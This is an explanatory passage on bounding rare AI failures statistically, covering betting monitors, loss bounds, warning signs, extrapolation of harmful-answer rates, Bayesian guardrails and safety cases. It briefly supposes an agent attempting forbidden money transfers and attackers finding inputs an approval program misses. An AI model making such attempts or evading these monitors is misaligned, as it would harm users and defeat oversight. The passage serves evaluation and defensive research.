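Kaur considers a tester who can do 100,000 runs and wants to know whether a system fails at a given rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 runs without a failure can't double the odds in favour of the lower one. Using similar prompts increases the number of runs needed. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in families of 25 with slightly correlated results, and each prompt provides only about 0.29 times as much evidence as an independent one. The tester would then need about 10 million clean runs instead of 3 million.

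A service with a billion runs a day completes 3 million in about four minutes. But somebody has to score them all, and any failure among them has already harmed someone.

A failure is also hard to interpret. A system that fails at exactly one in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million runs, so one failure is little evidence against the claim. An early failure is stronger evidence. If Skeptic bets on a rate of one in 10,000, a failure multiplies the capital by 100, which is enough to refute the claim within roughly the first 16,000 runs. After a million clean runs, Skeptic would have so little capital left that a failure would not refute the claim.

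### The first failure

A monitor that bets on failures gains capital only when the system fails, so a halt rule cannot prevent the first failure. The strictest rule stops the system at the first failure. If the claimed failure rate of one in a million is true, this rule has less than a 5% chance of a false alarm over 50,000 runs, but it still allows one failure. The fallback rule cannot prevent the first failure either, because its caution setting falls only after a failure. The operator would have to use the fallback on every run to rule out the first failure.

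A cap on the number of failures also does not limit the damage. One failure that costs $10 million does 67 times as much damage as 149 failures that cost $1,000 each. Safety standards therefore define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

### Betting on the size of the loss

Skeptic can bet on losses instead of counting failures. Let L_t be the loss on run t, which is zero or more, and suppose the developer claims that its expected value, given everything that has happened, never exceeds μ. A ticket costs μ and pays L_t. If Skeptic buys λ tickets per unit of capital, the run multiplies the capital by

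1 + λ(L_t − μ).

This is never negative if λ is between 0 and 1/μ. Ramdas and Wang give a bet of this form that requires only that losses are never negative, so Skeptic doesn't need to know how large they can be.

Suppose the developer claims an expected loss of at most $1 per run, and Skeptic plays λ = 0.00001. After 100,000 runs without a loss, Skeptic's capital has fallen from 1 to 0.37. A single loss of $10 million then multiplies it by about 101, to 37, which refutes the claim.

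Banks face a similar problem because international rules require them to estimate their expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. *On E-Backtesting* (2026) studies betting tests that detect when such estimates are too low. A developer could similarly claim that at most 1% of runs lose more than $100, and that those runs lose at most $500 on average. If so, the loss above $100 averages at most $4 per run (1% of $400), so $4 is a fair price for a ticket that pays the amount of a run's loss above $100.

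A halt rule based on losses still needs an upper limit on each loss. If the monitor uses the $1 bet above and stops the system when the capital reaches 20, the losses before the final run can total at most about $5.3 million over 100,000 runs, whatever their order. But the run that triggers the halt could itself lose $10 billion.

Evidence that losses are low also requires an upper limit on losses, B, because Skeptic must now sell tickets and be able to pay out on the largest possible loss. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) states the limit on sales for losses between 0 and 1. For losses up to B, the limit becomes 1/(B − μ) tickets per unit of capital. The paper's improved bets produced the narrowest intervals to date in simulations, but the limit on sales still applies. The next table shows how many loss-free runs Skeptic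 needs to support the claim that the expected loss is below $1 per run.

| Largest possible loss | Runs without a loss needed |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | About 3,000 |
| $1 million | About 3 million |
| $1 billion | About 3 billion |
| No limit | No number is enough |

The last row follows from a result in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021). If losses are only known to be nonnegative, no finite sample gives a useful upper bound on their average. For example, a system that loses $1 trillion once in a billion runs has an expected loss of $1,000 per run, but has a 99.7% chance of completing 3 million runs without a loss.

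*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists restrictions that other methods use, such as a known maximum, a known variance or a condition on how quickly large losses become rare. Clean runs can't confirm any of these, because they contain no large losses.

### Learning from warning signs

Blocked attempts and near misses happen more often than disasters, so testers can learn about them sooner. Suppose an agent can transfer money only if a separate program approves, and a disaster is a forbidden transfer that gets through. If the agent attempts no forbidden transfers in 3,000 runs, the tester can put its rate of attempts below 0.1%. If the program lets through at most one attempt in 1,000, the disaster rate is below one in a million, and the tester has shown this with 3,000 runs of the agent instead of 3 million.

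The saving depends on knowing how often the program fails. To learn this from the agent's own behaviour, the tester would need to see it make about 3,000 attempts, all blocked. At one attempt per 1,000 runs, that would take 3 million runs, so nothing would be saved. The tester can instead send the program 3,000 forbidden transfers directly. This works only if the test transfers are as hard to recognise as real ones, and an attacker would look for a transfer that the program doesn't recognise. If each of the two bounds has 95% confidence, the combined result has at least 90%.

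A monitor can also bet on attempts, and may be able to halt the system before any succeed. The cap on attempts then holds on every sequence, but it doesn't cap disasters, because the first attempt may succeed.

Jones and colleagues use a subtler warning sign, the small chance that a prompt the model usually refuses will still produce a harmful answer. They estimate this chance for each test prompt and use the ten highest estimates to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of prompts. They assume that the logarithm of the highest chance shrinks toward zero by a constant factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold.

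| Number of prompts | Chance of harm from the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1.7% | Forecast |

In this invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third at each step, from 6 to 4 to about 2.7 to about 1.8. In real tests of prompts seeking instructions for dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time.

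The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that the pattern continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who don't adapt, and acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. If someone invents a new kind of prompt that works every time, the forecast may be far too low.

Other methods make rare failures more common during testing and then correct for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and weighting each by how likely the original would be to produce it. With 500 samples, this can estimate a harm probability of about one in 10,000 for a given prompt, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answers about 95% of the time. But if the unsafe version rarely gives some harmful answer that the original might give,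 the sample can easily miss it. Similarly, auditors who favour suspicious logs can miss failures in the logs they rarely read.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) turns random numbers into prompts so that testers can search for rare failures with methods from engineering. Its estimates apply to the prompts this process generates, but attackers may write very different ones.

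Developers can also train a model to make its warning signs easier to extrapolate. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a risk score measures how close the model comes to failing each task, and training reduces errors in forecasts of the highest scores. The training can lower a task's score but not raise it. Testers would then have to check that low scores still mean low risk, since the model has been trained on the scores.

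### Bounding the harm from one action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to bound the probability that an action will cause harm before an AI system takes it. A guardrail could then block the action if the bound is too high.

Bengio and colleagues start with a list of theories. Each theory gives probabilities for everything the system might observe and for harm from any proposed action. Each also has a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data arrive. After each observation, Bayes's rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The updated weights are called posterior weights. They assume that one theory on the list is true and has a positive prior weight, though nobody knows which one.

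In the simplest case, the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The true theory's posterior weight then approaches 1, provided that no two theories make identical predictions. To get a cautious estimate, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product. With enough data, that theory's harm probability will be at least as high as the true probability, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

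An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The true theory may then never dominate, but Ville's inequality limits how far its weight can fall. Suppose Skeptic bets against the true theory using the weighted average of all the theories as a rival forecast. By Bayes's rule, Skeptic's capital is

(prior weight of the true theory) / (posterior weight of the true theory).

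The ratio of the true theory's prior weight to its posterior weight ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight always stays above δ times the prior weight. For example, if the prior weight is 10% and δ = 5%, the posterior weight always stays above 0.5% with probability at least 95%.

The guardrail can therefore discard very unlikely theories. It ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never discards the true theory. In that case, the highest harm probability among the remaining theories is an upper bound on the true harm probability, for every action and at every time.

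Suppose three theories disagree about whether a proposed action will cause harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is about 0.6%. If the true theory has a prior weight of 10%, the guardrail has to keep C, and the bound is 50%. If it has a prior weight of 40%, α can be almost 2%, so the guardrail can discard C and the bound falls to 1%. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the operator has to assume a minimum value for the true theory's prior weight.

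If a disaster is rare, the data may never distinguish A from C. The two could agree about everything the system has observed and disagree only about an action it has never taken. No number of runs without a failure would then change their relative weights, and the bound would depend on how plausible C seemed at the start. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem with records. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm remain equally supported until the recording fails.

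The true theory must also describe how attackers behave, since their choices affect the data. If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior weights may never settle. For example, if a coin is fair but the only theories listed are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, each theory's weight will repeatedly rise close to 1 and then fall close to 0.

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten possible actions, which explodes if the reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally weighted theories, including the true one, so a 95% guarantee required α below about 0.00005. At very low values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. At high values it blocked few actions, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values it did about as well as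 a guardrail that averaged the theories' harm probabilities.

A correct bound on the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. If an agent takes 25 actions and each has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, it has a 7% chance of avoiding an explosion.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a related guardrail that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that answers that are acceptable individually could together cause serious harm, so someone has to check or assume that they will not. Their main theorem puts an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound depends on how rare such predictors are before training and how much training favours them. No one can compute either quantity directly in practice.

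The theorem concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. It excludes honest mistakes due to lack of data, even a single irreversible one. Safety is also relative to the best prediction from the available data, and that prediction may miss a real hazard. The 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves testing its assumptions to future work.

The approaches differ in how they connect past evidence to the next action.

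| Approach | Main assumption | What it says about the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Clean runs | Scores are correct | Nothing, unless the next run resembles past ones |
| Bets that losses are low | The largest possible loss is known | Nothing about its probability of harm, but the loss can't exceed the maximum |
| Warning signs | Disasters stay rare relative to warnings | A bound, if the rate of warnings also stays the same |
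| Extrapolation from near-failures | Prompts come from the same distribution and the pattern continues | A forecast for a large set of prompts, not for one chosen by an attacker |
| Bayesian bound | The true theory is on the list with enough prior weight | An upper bound on its probability of harm, with a stated chance of error |

### Evidence from design and access limits

Limiting the damage a system can do reduces the number of clean runs needed to bound its expected loss. An agent that could lose $1 billion would need about 3 billion clean runs to show an expected loss below $1 per run. If its bank account holds only $1,000 and it can do no other damage, 3,000 runs are enough. The limit also caps the loss from the agent's next action, whatever that action is, as long as the agent can't bypass the limit.

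Evidence about a system's design can also reduce the number of test runs needed. Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before testing, that a system fails at most once in 10 million runs, and they don't know how the other 10% is spread over higher failure rates. The most pessimistic assumption is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is just over one in a million. If the runs are independent, about 830,000 clean ones are then enough for 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million. That is far fewer than the 3 million needed without the design evidence, but the result depends on the initial 90%.

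*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this kind of pessimistic calculation to runs that may not be independent, though the test cases must still match real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows which doubts about independence are most damaging. The assessor must allow for the possibility that a bad system's results are linked in a way that makes a clean record likely.

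A safety case, the kind of structured argument OpenAI is working towards, can bring this evidence together. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases that rely mainly on finding no problems at deployment. They contrast this with aviation, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument.

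Kaur likewise concludes that when a harm is sufficiently rare, the argument for safety must rest mostly on other evidence. For the bank-transfer agent, a safety case could combine a spending limit, tests of the approval program and a bound on the rate of forbidden attempts. Each would need its own justification, and a shared fault could undermine several at once. Kaur leaves open how to combine the strength of such different evidence into a single figure.
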